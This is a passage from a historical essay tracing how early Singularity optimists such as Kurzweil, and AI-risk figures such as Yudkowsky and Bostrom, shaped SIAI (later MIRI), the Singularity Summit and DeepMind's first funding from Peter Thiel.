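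Yudkowsky founded the institute that July with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, supplied the money. Yudkowsky says in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his doubts began with Atkins. It occurred to him that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning, and that Atkins was presumably one of them. Yudkowsky didn't want to take Atkins's money for a project that ignored Atkins's wish to stay alive, so he started working out how to give the AI a fallback morality in case it didn't discover one itself.

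The result was Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long design for an AI with benevolent goals. A draft came out on 18 April 2001, and the next day he revised *The Singularitarian Principles*. In the revised text, he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent" meant "super-ethical". He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would include kindness to people. He wrote that if superintelligences broke humanity up for spare atoms, perhaps they would be right and humanity wrong. His view at this point was closer to the one Larry Page later expressed to Elon Musk than to Musk's reply.

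In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky writes that in 2001 he treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan added to his old strategy. The Singularity Institute still meant to start coding as soon as it had the money, and he still argued against restricting the technology. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the real break to late 2002, when he looked back at his proposals from 1997, saw what they would have done if they had worked, and concluded that he wasn't ready to write an AI and had to stop.

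These essays are recollections by Yudkowsky, who says he can't bear to reread his old writings. He used the essays to teach a lesson about admitting mistakes, so he may have made the story neater than it was. But his texts from 1996, 2000 and 2001 fit his account well, including how slowly he changed his mind. The date of the final break is less certain. SIAI cancelled its programming language, Flare, in 2003, which fits his account, but that April he was still telling SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers".

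### What SIAI was for

SIAI's tax filings also show how its aims changed. According to Timelines, SIAI's stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The word "Friendly" doesn't prove that the founders were worried from the start, because organizations file these forms after the year they cover and the idea took hold in the winter of 2000–01. In 2007 the purpose became the development of "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, and SIAI made Ben Goertzel, who had been trying to build AGI for years, its director of research. Human survival first appeared in the statement in 2010. From 2013 the aim was to make sure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a good effect, and the institute would build such an intelligence itself only "as necessary".

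For its first decade, the leading AI risk organization was officially an AGI project. This affects how to interpret the career of Shane Legg, who took his forecast from Kurzweil around 2001 and may have come across Yudkowsky equally early. If he did so before the spring of 2001, he would have found a second optimistic source, with a plan to build AI by 2010 and very little about danger.

By the autumn of 2008, Legg was disagreeing with Yudkowsky in public. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he objected to solving friendliness before building the AI. He thought that anyone who worked on safety without a concrete design would miss important things. He also expected that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so the careful project would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there was no point in being first to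 build a machine that might kill everyone. Legg had made the case for building AGI in order to make it safe two years before he co-founded DeepMind.

Dario Amodei also heard about SIAI's work before he joined the industry. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, discussed SIAI with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an SIAI donor. Timelines records that Amodei was on their first phone call, more than three years before he went to Baidu and saw the results that convinced him.

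### Bostrom's forecast

Nick Bostrom's early work shows how close forecasts of AI were to warnings about it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as a mind that far outdoes the cleverest people at almost everything, from scientific discovery to social skills. He then outlined a case for expecting one by about 2033.

Bostrom began with the brain's computing power, as Kurzweil did. For an upper limit, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. That gives 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which he rounded to 10^17. For a lower limit he used 10^14, Hans Moravec's estimate from the retina. The fastest computer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower limit between 2004 and 2008 and the upper limit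 between 2015 and 2024. He expected the software to come from brain science and offered "a wild guess" of fifteen years.

This is very close to Kurzweil's argument, but Bostrom doesn't mention Kurzweil. Both relied on Moravec, who predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. Bostrom (1998) himself announced that paper to the Extropians, in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. So Kurzweil, the optimist, and Bostrom, the worrier, could have reached similar dates without either using the other as a source. Later they may have influenced each other. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom added that research on hearing also pointed to 10^14. *The Singularity Is Near*, published the month before, gives this as its second example.

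The warning takes up one paragraph near the end of Bostrom's paper. He writes that superintelligence might threaten human survival, and that people disagree about whether programmers could guarantee that it would obey them, or at least do no harm. If they can, companies and armies will build it. If they can't, he thinks someone will probably build it anyway, for profit or out of curiosity, or because some people wouldn't mind if machines gradually replaced humanity. He thanks Finney, Hanson and Anders Sandberg, another Extropian, for their comments.

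Bostrom expanded on the danger in two later papers. In 2002 he listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might destroy itself, and imagined one that turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematics problem. In 2003 he gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paper clips. But he concluded in the same paper that the safest course was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect people from nanotechnology. In 1999 Yudkowsky had given the same reason for hurrying. Bostrom never committed to the early date. In 2008 he explained that he had only outlined the case for it, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50 percent.

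### Bill Joy meets Kurzweil

Kurzweil prompted the most widely read warning of the period, which came from someone outside this circle. In April 2000, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a report for a New Jersey newspaper that autumn, summarizes its message as a warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species.

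Joy dates his unease to the day he met Kurzweil, at a technology conference in 1998. In the hotel bar, Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would merge with robots or become robots themselves. Searle replied that this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious. Joy had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction, but now an inventor he respected was saying it would happen soon. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which disturbed Joy more than it did Kurzweil.

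Even if Searle's objection was right, Joy still had reason to worry, because a machine doesn't need to be conscious to take someone's job or copy itself. Joy had assumed that chips would stop improving around 2010, but recent work on molecular electronics persuaded him that computers would be about a million times more powerful by 2030. That is 20 doublings, or one every 18 months, which is slower than Kurzweil assumed but still fast enough to worry Joy.

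By the standards of evidence used for the founders, this is a strong case of influence, because Joy named his source within two years and gave his reasons. Kurzweil persuaded him that dangerous machines were near. Joy was already familiar with the idea of such machines, having known about nanotechnology for a decade and spoken at a Foresight conference in 1989. He accepted Kurzweil's forecast but drew the opposite conclusion from it, three months before SIAI was founded.

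Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning giving up research into the most dangerous technologies. Almost everyone in the transhumanist circle opposed it, including Yudkowsky, the founder of SIAI, who agreed with Kurzweil that the research should not stop. Yudkowsky says he spent part of 2001 repeating the standard arguments against relinquishment when he should have been rethinking his plans.

### Kurzweil on danger

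Kurzweil answered Joy at length in *The Singularity Is Near*, in a chapter on the promise and peril of the new technologies. He agreed that the dangers were real. When he and Joy appeared on panels together, he recalled, he often ended up defending Joy against scientists who thought such machines were a century away. But he thought a general ban would take a totalitarian government to enforce and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it. He preferred narrow limits, such as Foresight's guideline against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and much more money for defences, starting with drugs against engineered viruses.

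Kurzweil had less to offer against a hostile AI. He conceded that no purely technical safeguard would work, because a greater intelligence would get around anything a lesser one designed. He cited Yudkowsky's work on keeping a self-modifying AI friendly and repeated Yudkowsky's warning that the first design must contain no mistake that people couldn't recover from. He trusted instead that AI would reflect human values if many companies developed it step by step in an open market and people took it into their own bodies and brains, because it would then be part of human society.

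Readers of the most influential optimistic book about AGI could learn from it that the problem SIAI worked on existed and that Kurzweil, the book's author, had no technical solution. Kurzweil was also open about the darker texts, and a website of his writings carries Vinge's *What is the Singularity?* (1993), which predicts that the human era will end.

### Good by default

Yudkowsky's change of mind shows that the two camps divided over whether AGI would be good for people if nobody made a special effort to ensure it. In January 2000 he believed that superhuman AI was possible, that people could build it within ten years and that it would transform everything, and he had already devoted his life to it. When he became afraid, he kept these beliefs and his commitment, and changed only his answer to that question.

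But optimists had different reasons for saying yes. The young Yudkowsky thought that intelligence brings morality with it. Page thought that whichever minds won would deserve to. Kurzweil thought that people would become the superior minds themselves. When Yudkowsky realized that a brilliant machine could have any goal, he refuted his own reason but hardly affected Kurzweil's, which depends on there being time for markets to discipline the machines and for people to merge with them. If a machine went from human level to far beyond it in a week, as an intelligence explosion might allow, there would be no time for either. The press release for the first Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to the Extropians, listed this question as a topic for Kurzweil, on a programme that also included Bostrom, Drexler and More.

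Outsiders found it hard to tell the camps apart. John Horgan, a science journalist, recalls in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, and the interview went badly.

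## The Singularity Summit, 2006 to 2012

Horgan's mistake was easy to make in 2008. Yudkowsky and Kurzweil had by then appeared together at two Singularity Summits, and Horgan himself debated Kurzweil at the third. The Summit ran from 2006 to 2012 and, according to MIRI, regularly drew more than 800 people. Kurzweil's readers, people who worried about AI, and investors interested in either group's ideas could all meet there, and DeepMind found its first major investor through the Summit.

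### Who founded it

The first Summit, a free one-day event, took place on 13 May 2006 in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches students about minds and computers, was the host, according to the press release that Yudkowsky forwarded to the Extropians. The co-sponsors were SIAI, Kurzweil's website, Peter Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, a design studio and a club of transhumanist students. Thiel, who had co-founded PayPal, moderated the event with SIAI's Tyler Emerson. Kurzweil, the keynote speaker, had published *The Singularity Is Near* eight months earlier.

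Later accounts disagree about who founded the conference. The *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) from SIAI, which had begun to call itself the Singularity Institute, credits only the institute. MIRI's archive of the conference also credits Kurzweil and Thiel, while *The Singularity Wars* credits the institute and Kurzweil. The first sentence of a 2012 Singularity University press release credits SIAI, but a later paragraph credits Kurzweil and Thiel. Singularity University had just bought the conference, and Kurzweil was the school's chancellor.

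In 2006 SIAI played down its role in the summit. Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a blog post from that April, called SIAI the main force behind the event. Emerson wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate, because "it's a Stanford event". He had reason to stress Stanford's part, because its name made a conference about superintelligence look respectable. But he was also the first press contact on the announcement, and by 2009 reporters described SIAI as the organizer. SIAI probably did most of the work from the start, with Stanford supplying the hall and its reputation. The press release doesn't state how much any sponsor paid.

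Under the same post, readers argued about whether SIAI welcomed the Singularity or feared it. One reader, Kip, thought its members were much too confident of a good outcome. Another commenter replied that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Kip then quoted the statement on SIAI's website that the institute existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". A commenter speaking for SIAI admitted that parts of the site were four or five years out of date. Yudkowsky had changed his mind by then, but someone who heard about SIAI at the first Summit and looked it up would have found an organization that seemed to want the Singularity to come as soon as possible.

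### Kurzweil's audience

Kurzweil is the only person who appears on all seven programmes in MIRI's archive. The press release for the 2009 Summit, The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, names him before Chalmers, a philosopher. The Summit was at the 92nd Street Y in New York, and a weekend ticket cost $498. More than 800 people came, according to *Machine Intelligence* (Myers, 2009), a Forbes article that reports "wild applause" when Kurzweil took the stage. At full price, 800 tickets would have brought in about $400,000, but some people surely paid less, and SIAI had to pay for the hall.

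A sceptical blogger for the magazine The New Atlantis (2009) also noticed how the audience treated Kurzweil. Kurzweil spoke last on the first day and ran twenty minutes over, which no other speaker did, although much of his talk came straight from his book. The blogger compared him to a king who comes down after the play to give his judgment, and thought people were rapt but not especially curious about what he would say.

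Two hedge-fund managers at the summit told Myers over lunch that they had flown in from London for the weekend because the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments. But Ariel Rabkin, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley who hadn't attended, told Myers that nobody he worked with had ever mentioned the Singularity. This is only one student's account, but it fits Legg's memory that most AI researchers disagreed with him.

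SIAI also listed Kurzweil as a board member. In *The Singularity Wars*, Joshua Fox wrote that Kurzweil had served in various capacities from 2007 to 2010, taking the starting date from Wikipedia. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of SIAI, replied that he thought Kurzweil had attended at most one board meeting. According to another comment, based on the minutes of those years, the cause was a miscommunication between Emerson and Kurzweil, and "Ray didn't know he was on the Board during most of the time".

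The commenter joined later and had no first-hand knowledge. But if the minutes are right, the most official link between Kurzweil, the best-known optimist, and SIAI, the main AI risk organization, was mostly nominal. It was more useful to SIAI, which could show donors a famous name, than to Kurzweil, who already had a bestseller and a website with a daily newsletter, and from 2008 had his own school. The Summit gave him a friendly audience once a year and a chance to answer his critics, which he spent a whole talk doing in 2009.

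### Thiel's fear of a late Singularity

Thiel seems to have come to the Summit through SIAI rather than through Kurzweil. Fight Aging! had credited Emerson with recruiting Thiel, but Emerson wrote in his correction to the blog that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him. Emerson was promoting SIAI, but he was also passing credit from himself to Yudkowsky. The blog already called Thiel SIAI's adviser and patron. By October 2009, according to Myers, Thiel had given the institute more than $100,000.

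At the 2009 Summit, Thiel asked the audience which of seven threats to humanity was the greatest: Iranian nuclear weapons, biological terrorism, unfriendly robots, a totalitarian world state, global warming, out-of-control nanotechnology, or the Singularity not happening soon enough (Notaro, *Singularity Summit Coverage*, 2009). Thiel himself feared the last one most, according to *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019).

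Thiel's argument was about economic growth. Lenders expect to be repaid because they expect the borrower, or the whole economy, to be richer by then. He thought the financial crisis had shown that those expectations were wrong. According to Discover's *Singularity Summit 2009*, he pointed out that the world had changed little compared with the science fiction of the 1950s, and that median wages in the United States had not risen since 1973.

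Small differences in growth matter a great deal over a few decades. Suppose a pension fund can keep its promises only if its assets grow by 3 percent a year for thirty years, which would multiply them by 2.4. If the economy slows and the assets grow by only 1 percent a year, they will multiply by 1.35, and the fund will have a little over half of what it owes. Thiel expected such a shortfall to lead to ugly politics, and he told the audience that capitalism in crisis would turn into totalitarianism. When someone asked what would happen if only the rich got the new technologies, he said he was more worried that nobody would get them.

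Thiel's view differed from those of both groups that had invited him. Kurzweil's forecast relies on technology speeding up, whereas Thiel thought that outside computing it had slowed down or stopped, which made the Singularity necessary but also less certain. Thiel was SIAI's patron, but he was afraid of delay, and unfriendly AI, the danger SIAI existed to prevent, was only one item on his list. Hurrying the Singularity could make that danger worse. According to Notaro's summary, Kurzweil said the same day that unfriendly AI was the biggest threat to humanity. In 2005 he had worried more about engineered viruses.

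Thiel also joined a panel with Yudkowsky and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to end ageing. Michael Vassar, SIAI's president, asked when each of them had realized he wanted to change the world. The New Atlantis reports that Thiel had wanted to be an entrepreneur since he was young, and that once he learned about the Singularity, it was natural to join in and "save the world". Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him not to. The blogger thought the audience was uncomfortable with Yudkowsky and found Thiel by far the most charming person on stage.

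When asked what he would study instead of the Singularity, Thiel said competition, which can be very good but can also crush people. He had played chess seriously when he was young, and thought it was better for him that computers had overtaken people at the game, because he stopped putting so much pressure on himself.

None of this shows when Thiel began to believe in AGI, or why. Of the five claims, he clearly accepted that AGI would transform the world and was worth money, and he hoped it would be good. He was least sure that it was near. He hasn't become more worried about the danger since. Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman opens with a dinner in November 2023 at which Thiel warns Altman that apocalyptic thinking about AI has spread too far inside OpenAI, according to *The Optimist, by Keach Hagey*, a summary in Pedro Doria's wiki. In a lecture in September 2025, Thiel said that a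 modern Antichrist would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes the remark from recordings and identifies the two as the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Thiel's greatest fear in 2009 was a late Singularity, so he was always likely to fall out with people who wanted to slow it down, even though the remark sounds like a complete reversal.

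### What the speakers talked about

SIAI organized the Summit, but few talks were about the danger of AI. The table sorts the 127 talks in MIRI's archive by title alone. Talks count under danger if their titles mention a risk or peril of AI or the Singularity, friendly or beneficial AI, laws for robots, or the intelligence explosion. Talks count under AGI if their titles concern building, measuring or forecasting advanced or human-level AI, copying the brain, or an obstacle to any of these. Talks that fit both count under danger. All others count under other subjects, including talks on narrow AI and those whose titles mention only the Singularity. Joint talks count once, and the table leaves out introductions, panels, debates, conversations, question sessions and follow-ups.

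| Year | Talks | AI danger | Progress towards AGI | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 2007 | 19 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 2008 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| 2009 | 26 | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| 2010 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| 2011 | 23 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| 2012 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 127 | 9 | 24 | 94 |

Only 7 percent of the talks were about danger, and about three quarters had no direct connection to AGI. Speakers discussed regenerating mice, personal genomics, the history of Bayes' theorem and a parrot researcher's work on animal intelligence. Fox wrote that the Summit was "always off-topic" for SIAI and closer to Singularity University's work, and these figures support his view.

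Titles are only a rough guide to what the talks covered. Goertzel's "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity" counts under other subjects, although he was surely talking about AGI. The 2006 press release says that Kurzweil would discuss how humans could stay in control, which his title doesn't mention, and that Bostrom, whose title is about existential risks, would ask whether superintelligence could help reduce them. Eight more titles could arguably go under danger, including Yudkowsky's "Cognitive biases and giant risks" and the novelist David Brin's, about why making gods would bother anybody. Moving all eight would bring the share to 13 percent. The archive may also be missing some talks, since it doesn't include "Replacing Our Bodies," a 2010 talk that Hodson mentions.

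SIAI staff gave five of the nine talks on danger. Yudkowsky gave three, Muehlhauser gave one, and Anna Salamon, whom *Singularity Summit 2009* (Orban, 2009) lists under the institute's name, gave one. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave no talk, and none of the talks had a title about danger. The other speakers mostly talked about their own work, and few of them worked on the risks of AI.

SIAI also invited people who doubted that the Singularity was coming, or at least coming soon. Douglas Hofstadter, whose *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had inspired Hassabis, spoke at the first Summit on "Trying to muse rationally about the Singularity scenario". The organizers had asked him how likely it was that a network of superminds would eclipse humanity within a few decades. The environmentalist Bill McKibben gave a talk called "Being good enough" at the same Summit, appearing from Maine as a life-size 3D image.

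In 2007, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called the Singularity "A Period Not An Event", and Norvig presented his figures on steady growth. The economist Tyler Cowen spoke about "The Great Stagnation" in 2011 and then debated it with Vassar. At the last Summit, in 2012, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell spoke on "AI and the Barrier of Meaning" and Kurzweil on "How to Create a Mind".

These invitations made the Summit look more like an academic conference than a rally. They also helped SIAI. According to Fox, the Summit was the institute's main publicity, because well-known scientists who agreed to appear tacitly endorsed its seriousness, if not its views. Sceptics gave this endorsement as much as believers did. A commenter under Fox's post had found it bizarre to offer a stage to people who disagreed with the institute, and was delighted when SIAI gave the conference up.

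### One minute with Thiel

The Summit had its largest effect on the AI industry in August 2010, when it returned to San Francisco and two of DeepMind's three founders spoke. Shane Legg gave a talk on "Universal measures of intelligence" and sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel, his former employer. Demis Hassabis, then 34, spoke about how to build AGI. Hodson writes that Hassabis stalled just before saying "AGI", as though he had only then realized what he was announcing. His opening slide carried DeepMind's logo, the first public mention of a company that didn't officially exist until 15 November.

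Hassabis rejected two existing ways of building AGI. Researchers in symbolic AI had tried to write down all the rules a thinking system would need, but he believed the brain was too subtle for that. Others were trying to reproduce the brain's physical networks, which he compared to trying to understand Microsoft Excel by opening up a computer and studying its transistors. This second objection applied at least partly to Kurzweil's plan to scan the brain. Kurzweil spoke at the same Summit on "The mind and how to build one".

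Hassabis proposed imitating the brain's general methods instead. His example was the way the brain learns by replaying experiences during sleep. DeepMind's first well-known program, which taught itself to play Atari games, did something similar. tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, explains that the program stored its moves and their results, then trained on random samples of them. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, so if the program had learned from each moment as it happened, the lessons would have interfered with one another.

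Hodson calls the lecture an alibi, since Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited to the Summit so that he could have a minute with Thiel. SIAI ran the conference and presumably sent the invitation. Legg had already won a prize from SIAI's Canadian namesake.

Accounts differ about how Hassabis got his minute with Thiel. According to Metz and colleagues, Yudkowsky introduced them at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco town house. Hassabis saw a chessboard in the living room and knew he was in luck, because he had prepared for a year to talk to Thiel about chess. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which draws on the same reporting, says he told Thiel that a bishop and a knight are worth the same, but each can do things the other can't, and the best players understand the difference. In tianpan.co's version, he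 told Thiel that the tension between the two pieces makes chess so remarkable.

Mallaby gives Legg a larger role. A Substack post about the biography, also titled *Book review*, says that Legg brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who then introduced both of them to Thiel. Hassabis left Yudkowsky out when he told the story to the Sunday Times. In that interview, quoted in a news story that Coggle reproduces, he said he had "literally one minute" with Thiel in a house with hundreds of other people, nearly all of whom had something to pitch.

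These versions are compatible, since Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and the remark about chess could have turned it into a proper meeting. Hassabis may leave Yudkowsky out because the story works better if preparation alone wins over the investor, or because he sees no reason to credit a man who now thinks DeepMind's work could kill everyone. Altman tweeted in 2023 that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding, which also supports the version that includes Yudkowsky. Hagey's biography instead credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of the founders.

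The remaining conflicts are about details of where events took place. Hodson describes the Summit in a conference hall on the edge of San Francisco Bay, and the Sunday Times story places the two men's meeting at Thiel's house afterward. LittleSis, a database about powerful people, places the meeting at the conference instead, and tianpan.co places the Summit itself at Thiel's mansion, probably because it merged the conference with the party.

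All accounts put Thiel's investment at £1.4 million, but Metz and colleagues convert this to about $2.25 million and tianpan.co to $1.85 million. The first figure is right, because it implies a rate of $1.61 to the pound, and the pound was worth about $1.60 in the autumn of 2010. The second implies a rate of $1.32, which looks like a recent exchange rate.

Thiel supplied 70 percent of DeepMind's initial £2 million in funding, according to Hodson. It was a small investment for a billionaire, and a belief in AGI wasn't the only reason to make it. *Book review*, the LessWrong post about Mallaby's book, says Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the idea was so clearly contrarian. Shortform's *The Tim Ferriss Show* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture firm Founders Fund, with championing the deal when most people considered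 AI a dead end.

According to the LessWrong post, Thiel had given up on investing further by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. tianpan.co reports that Founders Fund later backed out of leading a round meant to raise $65 million. It still put in $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million. An investor who was sure that AGI was coming would have had a strong reason to keep investing. The decision looks even worse in hindsight, since early investors made a return of 5,000 percent when Google bought the company in 2014. At that rate, Thiel's £1.4 million became roughly £70 million.

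SIAI brought the founders and the investor together, but Legg and Hassabis already wanted to build AGI, and Thiel already thought the Singularity was coming too slowly. The Summit had also introduced other people, or at least put them on the same programme. Jaan Tallinn, an SIAI donor who later invested in DeepMind, and Max Tegmark both spoke in 2011, and in 2014 they were among the founders of the Future of Life Institute. Chris Olah appeared in 2012 with other young people on fellowships from Thiel, and later co-founded Anthropic. There is no evidence that the Summit changed their careers, but by its last years a surprising number of the people who later mattered in AI had appeared there.

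### The sale of the name

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University announced that it had bought the Summit from SIAI, along with the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. SIAI agreed to change its name. Neither organization announced the price. Singularity University planned to expand the conference to match its own courses. SIAI was to remain a co-producer in some later years, but MIRI's archive ends with the 2012 programme.

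In the announcement, Muehlhauser said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since SIAI began. By 2012 most people who had heard the word associated it with Kurzweil and technology in general, and SIAI's own conference had helped spread that meaning. Fox thought the two organizations had settled the matter sensibly, because instead of fighting over the name, the one that got more use out of it paid the other to give it up.

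SIAI also sold because it wanted to shift from building a movement to doing research. Muehlhauser wrote in the newsletter that the institute had concentrated on building a movement for twelve years, through the Summit and through LessWrong, a website about rational thinking that Yudkowsky had started. He wrote that it could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research", because it had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a team to work on friendly AI. SIAI handed its courses on rationality to a new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality.

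It isn't clear how much of this the Summit had accomplished. In the discussion under Fox's post, Fox and the commenter who had read the board minutes both gave more credit to the writing on rationality, which they thought had attracted better people than writing about AI had. Ethan Dickinson, the newsletter's volunteer of the month, had transcribed videos of the 2012 Summit, but he had discovered SIAI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. The Summit was probably better at attracting money and famous names than at attracting researchers.

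The new work was on a much smaller scale. In November 2012 SIAI brought four people to its Berkeley office for a week to work on one mathematical problem about friendly AI. They were Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Barasz and Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI. SIAI reported that they had made enough progress for one to three papers. It was also trying to raise $230,000, less than the cost of 500 full-price tickets to the 2009 Summit.

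Early in 2013 SIAI announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. When it did market research on the name, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", so SIAI chose one as general as the names of university departments. Fox liked the new name because, he wrote, it got rid of two taboo words. Software companies had avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" since the field's collapse in the early 1990s, and he had worked at one that banned it even in the office.

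## Whether the optimistic current was enough by itself

By 2013 SIAI had given up the word "Singularity" and Kurzweil's side had kept it. But the two had shared a stage for seven years, and DeepMind had found its first large investor there, so it is hard to tell what the optimists would have achieved alone. The case that they would have achieved enough has four premises:

1. Kurzweil and his circle reached future AI leaders before the AI risk organizations did, or without them.
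2. They changed what those leaders believed.
3. The belief was strong enough to act on.
4. The leaders could have found money and colleagues without the AI risk organizations.

If all four are true, the industry would have had its believers and its AGI laboratories even if nobody had founded SIAI.

All four premises have to be true of the same people, though. Masayoshi Son had money and acted on his belief, but he seems to have got it from his own arithmetic. Shane Legg got his forecast from Kurzweil but had no money. Combining Legg's reading with Son's money doesn't show what either man would have done. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise, and treats them as unrelated, should be only 41 percent sure of all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The conclusion could still be true if the argument failed, since a founder might have come to AGI without Kurzweil or SIAI.

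### Readers who were already halfway there

Legg is the best example of a leader whom Kurzweil reached early, but he was already working for an AGI start-up when he read Kurzweil's book. Amodei was a physics student interested in big questions. People like them pick up *The Singularity Is Near* because they already find thinking machines plausible, so perhaps Kurzweil only told them what they were about to conclude anyway.

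Optimism about AI helps explain why people read Kurzweil, but it explains less well what they took from him. Plenty of people at AI start-ups in 2001 found thinking machines plausible, but few predicted AGI for 2028 and went back to university because of it, as Legg did. He got his date from two trends he took from Kurzweil.

Legg may have come across SIAI just as early, but that bears on his worry about safety and not on his forecast.

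### An old belief

People expected human-level machines long before Kurzweil. The encyclopedia article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* records that when Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control, he referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In that 1872 novel, a country has destroyed its machines for fear that they will evolve past their makers. The idea that progress accelerates is also old. Fisher and Severini point out that the historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on how quickly coal output doubled. He later extended it to human thought and expected the curve of progress to become vertical by 2025 at the latest.

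In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him. I. J. Good and Hans Moravec made their own forecasts, and the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* brought the idea of an intelligent machine to a wider audience.

The largest collection of such forecasts comes from SIAI, whose researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature back to the 1950s. They found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a usable date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed the collection in *How We're Predicting AI* and reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. If so, there was little reason to trust an AI researcher's date over Kurzweil's, or the reverse.

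The finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet recorded how each person had reached the prediction, but not whether the person was an expert. One option was "expert authority", which seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons as well as non-experts who relied on experts. Someone had read this category as a list of the experts. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had given reasons for some predictions and not others. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed that a misunderstanding between the co-authors had put a false conclusion into the paper.

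Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictor's occupation, and Grace published his figures:

| Who made the prediction | Human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The samples are tiny, as Armstrong says, but they suggest that AGI researchers thought more like futurists than like other AI researchers. They may have been reading futurists, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. The table can't distinguish between these explanations.

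The database also leaves out most people who did not expect human-level AI soon, because they rarely publish a date. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the 1970s, most thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, yet the database counts the whole survey as a single prediction. So the database shows that the belief had been around since 1950, but not how common it was.

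Turing, Good and Minsky believed AGI was possible before Yudkowsky founded SIAI in 2000. This supports the idea that the belief didn't depend on SIAI, but it also weakens the claim that Kurzweil changed people's minds, at least about whether AGI is possible. Belief in AGI could be quite independent of the AI risk organizations even if Kurzweil had very little influence on it.

Kurzweil did add a fixed date. He has said 2029 since 1999, and by 2011 Legg was also repeating an old forecast unchanged. Across the field, though, more than a third of the dated predictions put AGI 10 to 25 years away, whatever decade they were made in, so the expected date kept receding. A fixed date may turn out to be wrong, but people who accept it know how long they have to prepare, whereas a date that is always twenty years away gives them no reason to start now.

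### Waiting for results

Most people who read Kurzweil did not act on his ideas. Amodei went into biology and came to AI years later, after neural networks had begun to work. Gates praised the forecasts in 2005 and was still asking for a demonstration in 2022. Few professionals treated the books as evidence. Goertzel wrote in 2007, in a passage that Fisher and Severini quote, that the vast majority of AI researchers in universities and companies remained deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's sort of optimism.

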